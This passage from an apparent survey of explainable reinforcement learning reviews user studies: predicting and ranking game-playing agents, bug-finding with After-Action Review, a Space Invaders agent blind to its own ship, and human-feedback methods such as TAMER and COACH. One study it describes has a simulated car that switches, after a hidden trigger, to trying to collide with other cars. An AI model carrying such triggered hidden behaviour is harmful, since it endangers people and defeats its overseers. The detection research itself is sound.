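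A careful reader can follow these steps without learning anything about how the player deals with ghosts. In Michie's terms, the tree is executable but not intelligible. Everyone in the study had the tree, so the study did not compare them with people who had only watched the game. An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree, even if the original player would have moved differently. Participants in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) similarly used a written explanation to choose an agent's next move in a simulated search-and-rescue task, so their answers partly reflected how well they read the explanation.

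Other researchers have tested whether people can predict events further ahead than the next move. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested whether people could predict if a task would occur and which tasks might come next when several agents worked together. People predicted better when explanations covered the links between agents and marked what was uncertain than when they described each agent separately.

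*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) studied eight experienced real-time strategy players using MicroRTS, a simplified war game on a 16 by 16 grid. Its explanation is a graph whose nodes are the numbers of each kind of unit or building on each side. For every pair of nodes, a statistical model estimates how a change in one would affect the other if the remaining numbers stayed the same. The graph includes an arrow only if at least 97.5% of the estimates point in the same direction. In one graph, more blue barracks lead to more blue ranged units, which lead to fewer red heavy units.

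The experts answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen a few steps later. They got 8 out of 8 right with the graph for the current position and 4 out of 8 without it. Each expert answered different questions under the two conditions. If each answered one question per condition, an exact paired test gives p = 0.125, so the difference could easily be chance. The conditions also differed in more than the graph. Without it, the experts could look back at earlier positions and see scores for the importance of each feature, but with it they could not look back.

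The researchers call the study exploratory. Even if the benefit is real, it may not come from a better understanding of the player. Some arrows, such as the one from barracks to the units they produce, mostly reflect the rules of the game. Events several steps later also depend on the opponent.

Low accuracy is hard to interpret without some idea of how predictable a player is, and a program can provide a benchmark. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), people watched 20 steps of a character's behaviour and predicted its next five actions. A program that represents behaviour as short pieces of code predicted human-controlled characters as accurately as people did. A similar benchmark for Sky could help show whether participants had missed a pattern in its choices among good moves.

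Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, object to next-move prediction for a different reason. Reinforcement learning trains a player to collect reward over a whole game, so a single move may reveal little about the player's goal. They trained Ms. Pacman players with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life quickly. They showed 100 people a position with an explanation and asked which goal the player had.

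People identified the player's goal 53.0% of the time with a video of the player in a similar situation, 34.9% with a forecast of its next 40 rewards, and 22.5% with a saliency map. Random guessing would give 25%. The forecast helped mainly with the goal of losing a life, the only one with negative rewards. A fourth explanation described the player's next action, which would be the complete answer in a prediction task, but people who read it identified the goal only 28.7% of the time. They chose survival or eating dots in 255 of their 400 answers, although each goal was correct equally often. They may have assumed that the player had the goal a sensible person would have.

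## Can people find a learned player's faults and rank rival players?

People deciding whether to rely on a program, or which of several to choose, need to judge how good it is and where it goes wrong. They may not need to predict its next move, which is a different skill. Anyone who watches a few games can see that a player that moves at random plays badly, even though nobody can predict its moves. Conversely, a spectator may correctly predict that a player will ignore a threat without realising that this is a mistake.

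To check such judgements, researchers need players whose quality or faults they already know. Some researchers make copies of a good player, damage them by measured amounts, and hold a tournament between them. Others use a player with a known fault and ask people to find it.

### Damaged copies of one player

Dodge and colleagues made rival players for 9-4-4 by damaging copies of the network they had trained. The network receives the board as two grids, one with its own pieces and one with the opponent's. To make a copy worse, the researchers picked one layer and added a random number to every weight in it:

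w′ = w + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²)

The random numbers average zero, and the standard deviation σ controls how large they tend to be. The researchers applied four values of σ (0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10) to each of six layers, which gave 24 copies. They kept five that were spread fairly evenly in strength, along with the undamaged original.

They call the copies mutant agents, after mutation testing, in which software engineers deliberately break a program, for example by changing a plus sign to a minus, to check whether their tests detect the fault. Here a person with an explanation takes the place of the tests. Mutants take little computation to make because they need no further training, and researchers can make the task harder by choosing copies that are closer in strength.

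The drawback of noise is that it causes random errors, while training often causes systematic ones. For example, the copy of MENACE that had practised only against a flawless opponent consistently failed to exploit mistakes. Someone who can spot the effects of noise might still miss a systematic error like this.

The table lists the six players in their true order, taken from the tournament. The last column shows how many of the ten participants put each player in the right place.

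| Player | Noise (σ) | Damaged layer | Tournament wins out of 5,000 | Wins against random play | Correct placements out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | – | 4,470 | 98.2% | 7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 3,811 | 94.2% | 5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 3 | 2,712 | 92.9% | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 2,017 | 73.0% | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 1,474 | 81.4% | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 503 | 48.0% | 7 |

The totals make the middle of this order look clearer than it is. Player 3 won only 526 of its 1,000 games against player 4, which is not significantly different from an even match. Against player 6, the weakest player, player 3 won 778 games, player 4 won 858 and player 5 won 909 (a figure inferred from the totals), which reverses their overall order. A participant who compared these three by watching each play many games against player 6 would probably rank them in reverse.

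### Ten people rank six players

The participants, aged 20 to 68, came to the laboratory one at a time and had two hours to rank the six players from best to worst. They chose two players to watch, stepped through the game and thought aloud. After each game they answered written questions and rated both players' expertise from 1 to 5.

They could switch between the same three displays as in the later prediction study: the timeline, the board charts and the sorted display. The timeline marks the chosen square in colour, so a viewer can see whether the player took one of its top-rated squares. The board charts make a single square's score easier to follow through the game. The sorted display draws a new series of scores for each decision, and if the whole series lies near the bottom, the player's scores predict a loss wherever it moves.

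Two of the ten people ranked all six players correctly. The chance of doing this by guessing is 1 in 720, so at least some participants had learned a lot about the players. For the others, the researchers added up how many places each player was from its true rank:

total error = Σ |rank given − true rank|

Swapping two neighbours gives a total error of 2, and reversing the whole order gives 18. The participants' total errors averaged 3.8, although the individual errors printed in the same table add up to 4.0. Random orders would average 11.7. Participants also put an average of 2.9 players in exactly the right place, compared with 1 for random orders.

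People had the most trouble ranking players 3 and 4. Part of the reason may be that a player in the middle of the ranking can be confused with two neighbours, while a player at either end has only one. Players 1 and 2 were slightly closer in tournament wins than players 3 and 4, but more people placed player 1 correctly than player 3 or 4.

Dodge and colleagues use the term explanation resolution for how well an explanation helps people tell similar players apart. They borrowed it from microscopy, where resolution is the shortest distance at which two points still look separate. Telling player 3 from player 4 needs a much higher resolution than telling player 1 from player 6, which almost any explanation would allow. They propose measuring resolution by the average ranking error of people who use the explanation. As a demonstration, they grouped participants by the displays each had used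 most. The four who relied mainly on the timeline had an average error of 3.5, and the one who combined the board charts with the sorted display had an error of 6. These figures are weak evidence about the displays, because the groups were tiny and people had chosen the displays themselves.

The study had no group without explanations, so participants may have relied mostly on the results of the games to rank the players. Player 1 beat each of the three weakest players in more than 96% of their games, so a participant who noted only the winners could separate the top from the bottom without looking at a score. The four people who watched many games and spent less time on each had an average error of 2, compared with 5.6 for the five who watched fewer games more carefully. One of the two perfect rankings came from a person who watched 34 games, about a quarter of which the weaker player won.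 Another participant saw the best player only once, in a game it lost to player 3, and ranked it third.

Some people used the displays to find weaknesses. One noticed that player 3 gave low scores to obvious defensive moves. Another opened a game for each of the six players, advanced every game two moves at a time and compared the displays at the same stage. This person first thought a steep slope in the sorted display indicated a good player, but dropped the idea after seeing more moves. Testing whether such observations improve rankings would require a comparison with people who saw the same games without the displays.

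The ratings that participants gave after each game could also be used to rank the players. Averaged over all participants, these ratings followed the true order more closely than the final rankings did. Averaging cancels out some individual mistakes, though, so each person's ratings were not necessarily more accurate than their ranking.

### After-Action Review for AI

The written questions came from a procedure for assessing learned players. In the mid-1970s the US Army devised the After-Action Review, a structured discussion of what happened in a training exercise and why. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted it for one person assessing a program. They were concerned that people without a procedure would assess the same program in very different ways. The review has seven steps:

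1. A facilitator explains the game and how the assessment will work.
2. The facilitator explains what the player is trying to achieve.
3. The assessor says what should happen in the next few rounds.
4. The assessor watches those rounds and describes what actually happened.
5. The assessor says why it happened, notes anything good, bad or interesting, and then sees the player's explanation.
6. The assessor says whether they would let the player make such decisions for them and what they would change.
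7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for the rest of the game, the assessor sums up what they have learned.

The order matters because assessors commit to an expectation before they see the move, and to a reason before they see the explanation. This makes it harder for them to accept the explanation uncritically. In the ranking study, participants answered the questions after whole games and skipped step 3, because the only thing that "should" happen was for the player to win.

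The team first tried the procedure with 11 students, and most said it kept their thinking organised. But some read too much into the explanation, which was a tree of possible moves and replies. One felt certain that the player was planning to destroy a particular base, although the player looked only two states ahead.

In a second study with 22 students, some saw only the value of each possible move, while others also saw the replies and positions that the player predicted. The students who saw the predictions made 48 comments that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from the others. The four faults reported by students who saw only values were all disagreements with the player's strategy, such as its failure to spend its money. Students who saw the predicted positions could also compare them with what happened next and notice when the predictions were wrong. This advantage should carry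 over to other players that search ahead, because their predictions can be checked in the same way.

### A controlled search for bugs

Neither study compared assessment with the review to assessment without it. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, using Tug-of-War, a strategy game built in StarCraft II that is much larger than 9-4-4. Each side buys buildings that produce three kinds of troops and sends the troops down two lanes towards the enemy's bases. A game lasts at most 40 rounds.

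The 65 participants had played strategy games for at least ten hours but had never taken an AI course. A coin toss decided who used the review. Everyone watched the same learned player lose a game, paused at two decisions and marked problems in the same explanation. The explanation showed five of the 20 moves the player had considered, with the expected replies, the expected positions and the chance of winning.

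Five of the ten bugs to find were in the network that predicted the next position. In one case, it predicted two troops of a certain kind, although the only suitable building could produce just one per round. The other five were in the network that estimated the chance of winning, which gave one move a chance above 99% and a very similar move 0.1%. The researchers could use such errors as ground truth because anyone who knew the game could recognise them as impossible.

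Recall is the share of the ten bugs that a participant found, with partial credit for locating a bug without fully describing it. Precision is the share of a participant's reports that matched a bug.

| | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 32 |
| Average number of reports | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The difference in recall is large and very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.0001). The evidence for better precision is weaker (p = 0.046). People who used the review filed about twice as many reports and found nearly three times as many bugs, so most of the gain came from reporting more problems and the rest from choosing them better. The recall ratio of 2.9 is a better guide to how much more they found than the figure of 5.9 that Khanna and colleagues use to describe these participants as almost six times as likely to find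 any particular bug. The 5.9 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities.

The experiment shows that the review worked as a whole, but not which parts of it helped. People using the review had to finish one row of the explanation before starting another, say why each problem had occurred, and suggest a change. They could also label problems, for example as "battlefield counting issues", and they spent more time on the task. Those who used labels about AI, counting or the game tended to find more bugs, but this may be because they understood the game better. A control group with the same amount of time and a plain checklist would help separate these effects.

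Even with the review, people missed more than three-quarters of the bugs, and most of their reports did not match any bug. The task was also easier than a real inspection would be. In pilot sessions, people rarely found some of the natural bugs, so the researchers exaggerated those bugs to avoid a floor effect. They also removed most of the explanation and kept the parts that contained bugs. Both groups had these advantages, so the comparison between them is fair, but recall would probably be lower for bugs in their natural state.

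### A player that could not see its own ship

A fault can also stay hidden because it does no visible harm. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021), 60 people tried to identify a flawed player of Space Invaders, an arcade game in which a ship shoots at approaching aliens. The researchers had trained the player with the part of the screen showing its own ship covered. It still got almost the same average score as a normal player, so people could not detect the fault from the score.

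Finding a suitable flaw took several attempts. A player that could not see half the screen stayed in the other half, and one that could not see bullets spent most of its time hiding behind barriers. People would have noticed either flaw by watching. The team also decided against a prediction task, because learned players can succeed at arcade games in ways people find unintuitive.

The explanation was a counterfactual state, an altered version of the screen in which the player would choose a different action. One network compresses the screen and removes the information that reveals the player's choice. Another rebuilds the screen from this compressed version and the probabilities of the player's actions. The program shifts the player's internal representation just far enough to change its choice, then gives the new probabilities to the second network, which draws the altered screen. The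 ship might appear in a new place in the normal player's altered screens, but it never moved in the flawed player's, because the ship's position did not influence that player's choices.

Participants first played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each player. They then said which one was malfunctioning and whether it was blind to the aliens, bullets, ship or barriers. Next they studied ten explanations of each player, ticked the objects it seemed to pay attention to, saw a chart of their answers, and answered the original questions again. For half of the participants the explanations used the altered screens, and for the other half they used the most similar real screen, from a store of 25 million, in which the player had chosen a different action.

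| | Altered screens | Similar real screens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 | 30 |
| Identified the flawed player from the videos | 57% | 63% |
| Identified it after the explanations | 90% | 47% |
| Named the flaw after the explanations | 60% | 17% |

Both groups had more time to think, answered the same questions about objects and saw a chart of their answers. If these things had caused the improvement, the people who saw real screens should have improved too. The final difference in how many people identified the player, 27 against 14, is far too large to be plausibly due to chance, but the drop from 63% to 47% among people who saw real screens could easily be chance (p = 0.14). Many of those screens differed from the original in several ways at once, and in some the ship had moved, which hid the flaw.

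Nobody in either group named the flaw after watching the videos. Random guessing would have produced about seven correct answers among 60 people, so participants had probably ruled out the ship because the player seemed to control it well. The videos misled them, so the altered screens corrected a false belief as well as adding information.

This is the clearest case so far of an explanation helping people find something they could not see in the play itself, but the test conditions were favourable. Participants knew that exactly one of the two players had a faulty sensor, and they chose from four possible faults. The altered screens suit this kind of flaw especially well because they show which objects affect the player's choice. The researchers also adjusted a setting for the flawed player to make the changes in its screens easier to see, so the two players' explanations may have differed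 for reasons unrelated to the flaw. An inspector who did not know there was a flaw would not know to make this adjustment.

### Faults that appear only sometimes

Newer studies have asked people to find other kinds of fault. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), 13 graduate students looked for the event that made a simulated car change its behaviour. The car followed one policy until a trigger occurred, then switched to another, which in some tasks tried to collide with other cars. A spectator could watch the car for a long time without seeing anything wrong, so the students had to decide which situations to look at as well as interpret what they saw.

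*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised experiment in which 70 participants, 37 with explanations and 33 without, tried to work out which features of a player's surroundings had led to an undesirable action. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) tests repairing a fault rather than just finding it. This is a stricter standard because a person can recognise that a player is faulty, as several of Olson's participants did, without knowing what to repair.

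Researchers have also extended the After-Action Review to people who work alongside a program. In *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review*, Gu, Siu and colleagues (2024) built a tool for teams of one person and one program constructing a house in Minecraft. Afterwards, the person can replay the session from both points of view and ask a language model questions, which it answers using records of what the program observed and did. The person does not have to search the records, but a fluent wrong answer could create a false belief about the program. The paper cites earlier work in which a language model's explanations of a robot's records were clear but not consistently accurate.

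### Explanations for different ways of solving problems

In the ranking study, no single display suited most people. Two participants used little except the timeline, half stayed with one display for at least ten minutes before moving to another, and two often switched back and forth. Averaging results over such different people can hide the fact that an explanation helps some and hinders others.

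Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, tested whether a redesign could serve more of them. A product team had taken the 9-4-4 program and its displays and examined them with GenderMag, a method for finding software features that exclude some users. It considers five differences in how people solve problems:

- why they use technology
- whether they gather a lot of information before acting or follow the first promising clue
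- how confident they are with computers
- how willing they are to risk unfamiliar features
- whether they prefer to learn step by step or by tinkering

These styles differ on average between men and women, but the method is based on the styles, not on anyone's gender. The team reviewed the program from the point of view of an invented user called Abi, who is cautious, is less confident with computers, and wants full information before acting. Their 13 changes included showing exact percentages when users point at a score and adding a list of the player's five highest-rated squares at its last move.

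The experiment compared 34 people who used the original version with 35 who used the new one. Participants watched three games, predicted 17 moves and described the player's behaviour and flaws. The player's creator helped devise a scoring system for these descriptions. For example, participants gained 15 points for noticing that the player did not consider its opponent's moves and lost 15 for writing that the player was learning.

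People who used the new version averaged 129 points, compared with 109 for those who used the original (p = 0.049). That p-value comes from a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement. A two-sided test would give p = 0.098, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Hamid and colleagues chose the one-sided test because earlier studies of GenderMag had reported only benefits. The score also goes up every time a person makes a point, so people who write more can score higher without understanding more.

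With the new version, people were more likely to write that the player chose high-scoring squares and ignored its opponent, and less likely to call it random or illogical. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people mentioned any of the scoring system's three flaws: miscalculated scores, moves that did not follow the scores, and missed chances to win or block. The redesign therefore improved people's understanding of how the player worked more than their ability to find its mistakes.

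People who shared at least three of Abi's five styles averaged 141 points with the new version and 113 with the original (p = 0.030, again one-sided). The gender gap was 45% smaller with the new version. Most groups with the opposite styles also scored higher, though by less. This pattern fits the idea that designing for neglected users can help everyone, but the groups are too small to establish who gained most.

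Predictions got slightly worse, if they changed at all. The average loss in value was 0.126 with the new version and 0.113 with the original (p = 0.089). The list of five squares seems to be part of the reason, because it showed the scores from before the opponent's latest move. At one point in the first game, the opponent's move changed the position so much that the player's next choice was not on the list. Twenty of the 34 people with the original version predicted that choice correctly, compared with 8 of the 35 who could see the list.

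## Do explanations improve the feedback people give to a learner?

People who find a fault in a learned player may be able to correct it by giving feedback, even if they can't program. The person watches the player, forms a view of what it is doing, and responds with praise, a correction or a demonstration. The player changes its policy, and the person watches again. Much of the training of language models also relies on this loop. If the person's view of the player is wrong, the feedback may be wrong too, so an explanation could help by improving that view.

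### How sensible praise can teach the wrong thing

*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used a row of four tiles with a door at the right end. A virtual dog steps left or right, and the teacher wants it to go home through the door from every tile.

Imagine a teacher who gives +1 for each step towards the door and −0.5 for each step away. The teacher means these as comments on single steps. But suppose the dog treats them as points to collect, and the session ends when it goes home. From the tile next to the door, going home earns 1 point. Stepping back and returning earns a total of 0.5, and the dog can then do it again. If each point counts for 10% less with every step of delay (a discount factor γ of 0.9), pacing back and forth forever is worth

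(−0.5 + 0.9 × 1) / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.1

This is more than twice the value of going home, so the dog learns to pace in front of the door. Each response was reasonable, but the teacher was wrong about how the dog would use them. If γ were 0, the dog would consider only the next response, and the same feedback would send it home. Chuang and colleagues cite earlier work in which people failed to teach a route on a three-by-three grid, often because the learners found cycles like this one.

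A teacher can also be wrong about what the learner already knows. The dog starts next to the door, so a little praise soon makes it go home every time. It has still learned nothing about the other three tiles, though the teacher may think it is fully trained. To teach those tiles, the teacher first has to drive the dog away from the door, by punishing the right move or rewarding the wrong one, and then undo that training.

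Chuang and colleagues recruited 791 people online to teach three dogs each, with at most 40 steps per dog. Most of the dogs used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here Q(s, a) is the dog's estimate of the value of step a from tile s, r is the person's response, and s′ is the next tile. The maximum is over the steps available there, and α sets how strongly the latest response changes the estimate. The researchers proved that an ideal teacher who knew the learning rule could teach all these dogs equally fast, in 11 steps on average. But people succeeded with about half of the dogs with a γ of 0 and less than a quarter of those with a γ of 0.9. They also did poorly with two other kinds of dog that ignored the future but reacted to the total or average of all past responses. People seem to teach best when the learner reacts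 strongly and predictably to their latest response.

### TAMER: learning to predict approval

Another solution is to design the learner around the way people give feedback. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which predicts how much the trainer will approve of each possible action and takes the one with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up future approval, so a dog that learned this way would have no reason to pace to collect more of it. Knox and Stone leave out future approval because they assume the trainer has already considered an action's consequences when judging it.

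They tested it on Tetris, in which the player fits falling pieces together to complete rows, which then disappear. The program describes each possible placement of a piece by a list of numbers f, such as the change in the number of holes. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to predict the trainer's approval:

Ĥ(s, a) = w · f(s, a)

After the program places a piece, the trainer can press a key for approval or disapproval, which gives a number h. The program then corrects its weights:

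w ← w + α [h − Ĥ(s, a)] f(s, a)

Suppose all the weights are 0, the program makes two new holes, and the trainer responds with −1. With a step size α of 0.1, the weight for holes becomes 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2. Each new hole now lowers predicted approval by 0.2 on any board. If the trainer presses nothing, the weights stay the same, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

In faster games, people respond too late to show which action they mean, so TAMER divides the credit among recent actions. For a driving task with an action about every 0.15 seconds, Knox and Stone assumed that responses come 0.2 to 0.6 seconds after the action, with every delay in that range equally likely. An action that lasted from 0.45 to 0.30 seconds before the key press gets 0.15/0.4, or 37.5%, of the credit.

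Nine people trained Tetris players, and at least a quarter of them could not program. After two practice runs, their players cleared an average of 65.89 lines in the third game. A program that learned without a trainer cleared about 5 lines at that stage and reached 50 after 120 games. However, the best methods of the time cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the player further.

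### COACH: approval relative to current behaviour

TAMER works best if a trainer always gives the same response to the same action. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as a player improves, but they did not test this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*.

Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones, but the researchers had programmed its behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds, one group saw a "bad" dog that walked straight through the green squares, another saw an "alright" dog that took a detour, and a third saw a "good" dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the feedback each group gave to the dog's first step in that round, on a scale from −50 to 50.

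| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Average response to the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

The "bad" group's responses differed significantly from those of both other groups (p < 0.01). The evidence that this group's typical response was above zero is weaker because it relies on a one-sided test. Participants had been told in advance whether their dog was bad, alright or good, so their responses may have been influenced by the label as well as by what they saw. Either way, people judged the step against what they expected from that dog.

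MacGlashan and colleagues built this comparison into COACH, or Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It treats feedback as an estimate of an action's advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the value of following the current policy from the start. Suppose the route through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. If the dog nearly always crosses the green squares, the detour has an advantage of about +6. Once it nearly always takes the shortest route, the advantage is about −4. A trainer can therefore praise the detour at first and criticise it later without being inconsistent.

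The update, given in its simplest form by *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), is

θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, π(a | s) is the probability of the action, and f is a response of −1, 0 or +1. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction and criticism moves it the opposite way.

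The same praise can have different effects under TAMER and COACH. Suppose a trainer has praised a robot with many quick key presses for staying still, and TAMER now predicts an approval of 5. If the trainer later presses the key only once, TAMER receives a response of 1, 4 less than predicted, and the robot becomes less likely to stay. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on a real robot, which moved off after being praised for staying. Under COACH, any praise makes the action more likely. They also used COACH to teach the robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes, but the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the method worked.

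COACH depends on the trainer having an accurate mental model of the learner, because giving feedback equal to the advantage requires knowing the learner's policy. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that people can only estimate that policy by watching. Someone who thinks the dog still crosses the green squares will praise the detour, even if the dog has already learned the shortest route, and COACH will then make the detour more likely. Showing the trainer the current policy might prevent this mistake, but MacGlashan and colleagues did not test that. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can learn a worse policy than it should even when the feedback does equal the advantage. They proposed a new version and proved that it converges for this and two other kinds of feedback.

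### Explanations given by people

Praise and criticism don't include reasons. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020) let trainers give a reason by marking the parts of the screen that mattered for their judgement. Their method, EXPAND, makes copies of the screen and blurs everything outside the marked areas by different amounts. It applies the trainer's judgement of "good" or "bad" to the copies as well as the original. It also trains the network to give each action the same value on the blurred and original screens, so the network learns to ignore the unmarked areas.

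The researchers first used simulated trainers, with five runs on each of five games. In a small taxi game and in Pong, EXPAND needed about 35% less practice and feedback than the methods that used judgements alone. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than one of those methods. Blurring the screen without regard to which areas mattered didn't help, so the benefit came from the marked areas.

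In the trial with human trainers, on the driving game Enduro, people had at most 30 minutes to give feedback. They gave an average of 2,026 judgements with markings using EXPAND and 2,405 without markings using the comparison method. These counts exceed one judgement per second and probably include copies, since the program applied each response to all the frames from the previous two seconds or so. The player trained with EXPAND did better. Marking took little effort, partly because software highlighted the cars and lanes and trainers only had to remove the irrelevant highlights. With only three runs of each method, the trial shows that people can provide such markings but gives only a rough idea of how much the markings help.

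These trainers explained the game to the learner. They needed to know which cars mattered on the road, but not what the network was paying attention to. The concepts used to train a Connect Four player in *State2Explanation* also explained the game to the learner. Neither experiment tests whether people give better feedback once they understand the learner.

### Explanations given to people

Few studies have directly tested whether explanations improve the feedback people give to a learner. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have paid more attention to how programs learn from feedback than to whether people can tell if their feedback improved a policy. The existing tests measure the quality of feedback indirectly, through the player it produces. In a solved game, researchers could also compare each piece of praise or criticism with perfect play.

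In an early test, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) had 51 people train TAMER, an agent that learns from human feedback, to play Tetris (*Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*). Some people used the ordinary interface, some also saw a chart of the agent's performance over time, and others saw a chart of its uncertainty about its moves. Both charts led people to train for longer and give more feedback, with the uncertainty chart drawing the most. The performance chart produced agents that played better than those trained with the ordinary interface, but the uncertainty chart produced agents that played worse.

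The program measured uncertainty by how well past feedback covered similar situations, so even bad feedback reduced it. Li and colleagues suggest that trainers tried to reduce the uncertainty and paid less attention to whether their judgements were right, and their simulations of such trainers support this. The amount of feedback is therefore a poor measure of its quality. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues studied another Tetris player, programmed to choose worse moves whenever people gave feedback less often. People gave it more feedback as a result, but the effect on what it learned was unclear.

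Chuang and colleagues tested a more detailed display, which showed all participants the dog's current values and the step it planned from each tile. For half of them, the display also changed as they moved the feedback slider, so they could preview the effect of a response before giving it. Even with the dog's plans displayed, most people failed to teach most dogs, and the preview did not significantly change how many they taught successfully (p = 0.42). Among the successes, the preview saved about two steps on average, compared with a typical total of 20 to 25.

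The clearest positive result comes from Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024), in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*. They asked 26 people to teach a simulated robot to reach two goals on a grid from any starting square. Participants gave demonstrations in batches of five, steering the robot along routes of their choice. After each batch, the program estimated which squares the person valued and planned a route from every square. As an explanation, one group then watched five routes the robot would now take, with successes and failures in about the same proportion as over the whole grid. The other group saw such routes only at the end of the study. Both groups saw the percentage of squares from which the robot reached a goal, and continued until this figure passed 95% or they had given ten batches.

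Every robot taught by the group that saw the routes reached 100%, and that group needed fewer demonstrations. In the other group, six people used all ten batches, and four of their robots never reached 100%. People who didn't see the routes could tell that the score had stopped rising but not where the robot was failing, and some kept repeating similar demonstrations. One person who had seen the routes realised that "it's not going to learn from one side". This is the same problem as the untaught tiles in the dog's garden.

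Participants also predicted the robot's next action from each of five squares, and which goal, if any, it would reach from each of five squares. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of five.

| Prediction | Saw the routes | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Next action, after the first batch | 2.31 | 1.54 |
| Next action, after the last batch | 4.00 | 3.31 |
| Goal reached, after the first batch | 3.30 | 1.90 |
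| Goal reached, after the last batch | 4.80 | 3.90 |

The first predictions are the fairer comparison because, by the end, the robots in one group always reached a goal, which made them easier to predict. After the first batch, people who had not seen the routes did little better at predicting the goal than the 1.67 correct answers expected from guessing among three options. People who had seen the routes understood the robot better and taught it better, which fits the idea that an accurate mental model improves teaching. But the routes also showed where more demonstrations were needed, so people could have taught better just by starting where they had seen the robot fail. The score also counted either goal as a success, even though participants were supposed to teach the robot to prefer one goal and use the other only when the first was too far away.

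The choice of routes also matters. Gu and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Sena and Howard showed people the routes a robot had learned. Teaching improved when the routes showed how far the robot could generalise from its lessons, but not significantly when the routes began at places the person had already taught or had chosen to look at.

A recent experiment compares behaviour with words. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, had 12 people guide a real robot arm as it carried a mug. The mug had to stay upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and people. The program assumes that the probability of a demonstrated path τ is proportional to

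exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

where φᵢ measures one feature of the path, such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much that feature matters to the person, and βᵢ is how much attention the person paid to it. If βᵢ is 0, every value of θᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well. The program cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was busy keeping the mug upright.

Each participant gave new demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot arm carry out what it had learned, and after reading a sentence that named the feature the robot was unsure about. The researchers ensured that the sentence was always correct. Only the sentence improved what the robot learned, and the difference from the other two conditions was significant (p < 0.001).

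However, the program also gave extra weight to the named feature when it learned from those demonstrations, which it did not do in the other conditions. When the researchers used the same weighting throughout, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). Without the extra weight, the demonstrations given after the sentence made the robot slightly worse. The sentence did change what people did, since most said they had concentrated on the named feature, but much of the benefit came from the extra weight the program gave that feature.

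Watching the routes on the grid helped, but watching the arm didn't. One likely reason is that a route that never reaches a goal is an obvious failure, and its starting square shows where to teach next. A poor path for the mug could have any of four faults, and people who watched the arm often picked the wrong one.

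## Does feeling that one understands match understanding?

People's ratings of their own understanding, trust or satisfaction may not match their performance. In the Connect Four experiment, people tended to agree that their play had improved even when their scores had not. Some studies use only these self-reports, which take a minute to collect and don't have to be checked against a correct answer.

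*Measures for explainable AI* (2023) defines satisfaction with an explanation as the degree to which users feel they understand the system well enough. It provides a questionnaire in which users rate their agreement with seven statements from 1 to 5. One statement is that the explanation has enough detail. The paper lists separate methods for finding out what users actually understand, and notes that people can feel satisfied with a patchy or wrong understanding.

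Psychologists call one form of this mistake the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil found that people believe they know how a zip or a bicycle works until they have to explain it in detail. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises this work and a later study by Chromik and colleagues, in which participants felt they understood an AI model after seeing explanations but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

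Games make it easy to compare how well people think they understand a system with how well they actually do. A researcher can ask someone how sure they are of an answer, then check the answer against a perfect search of the game or the system's known goal. Because both measurements come from the same person, and often from the same question, the researcher can see whether the confident people are the ones who are right.

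### An explanation with nothing in it

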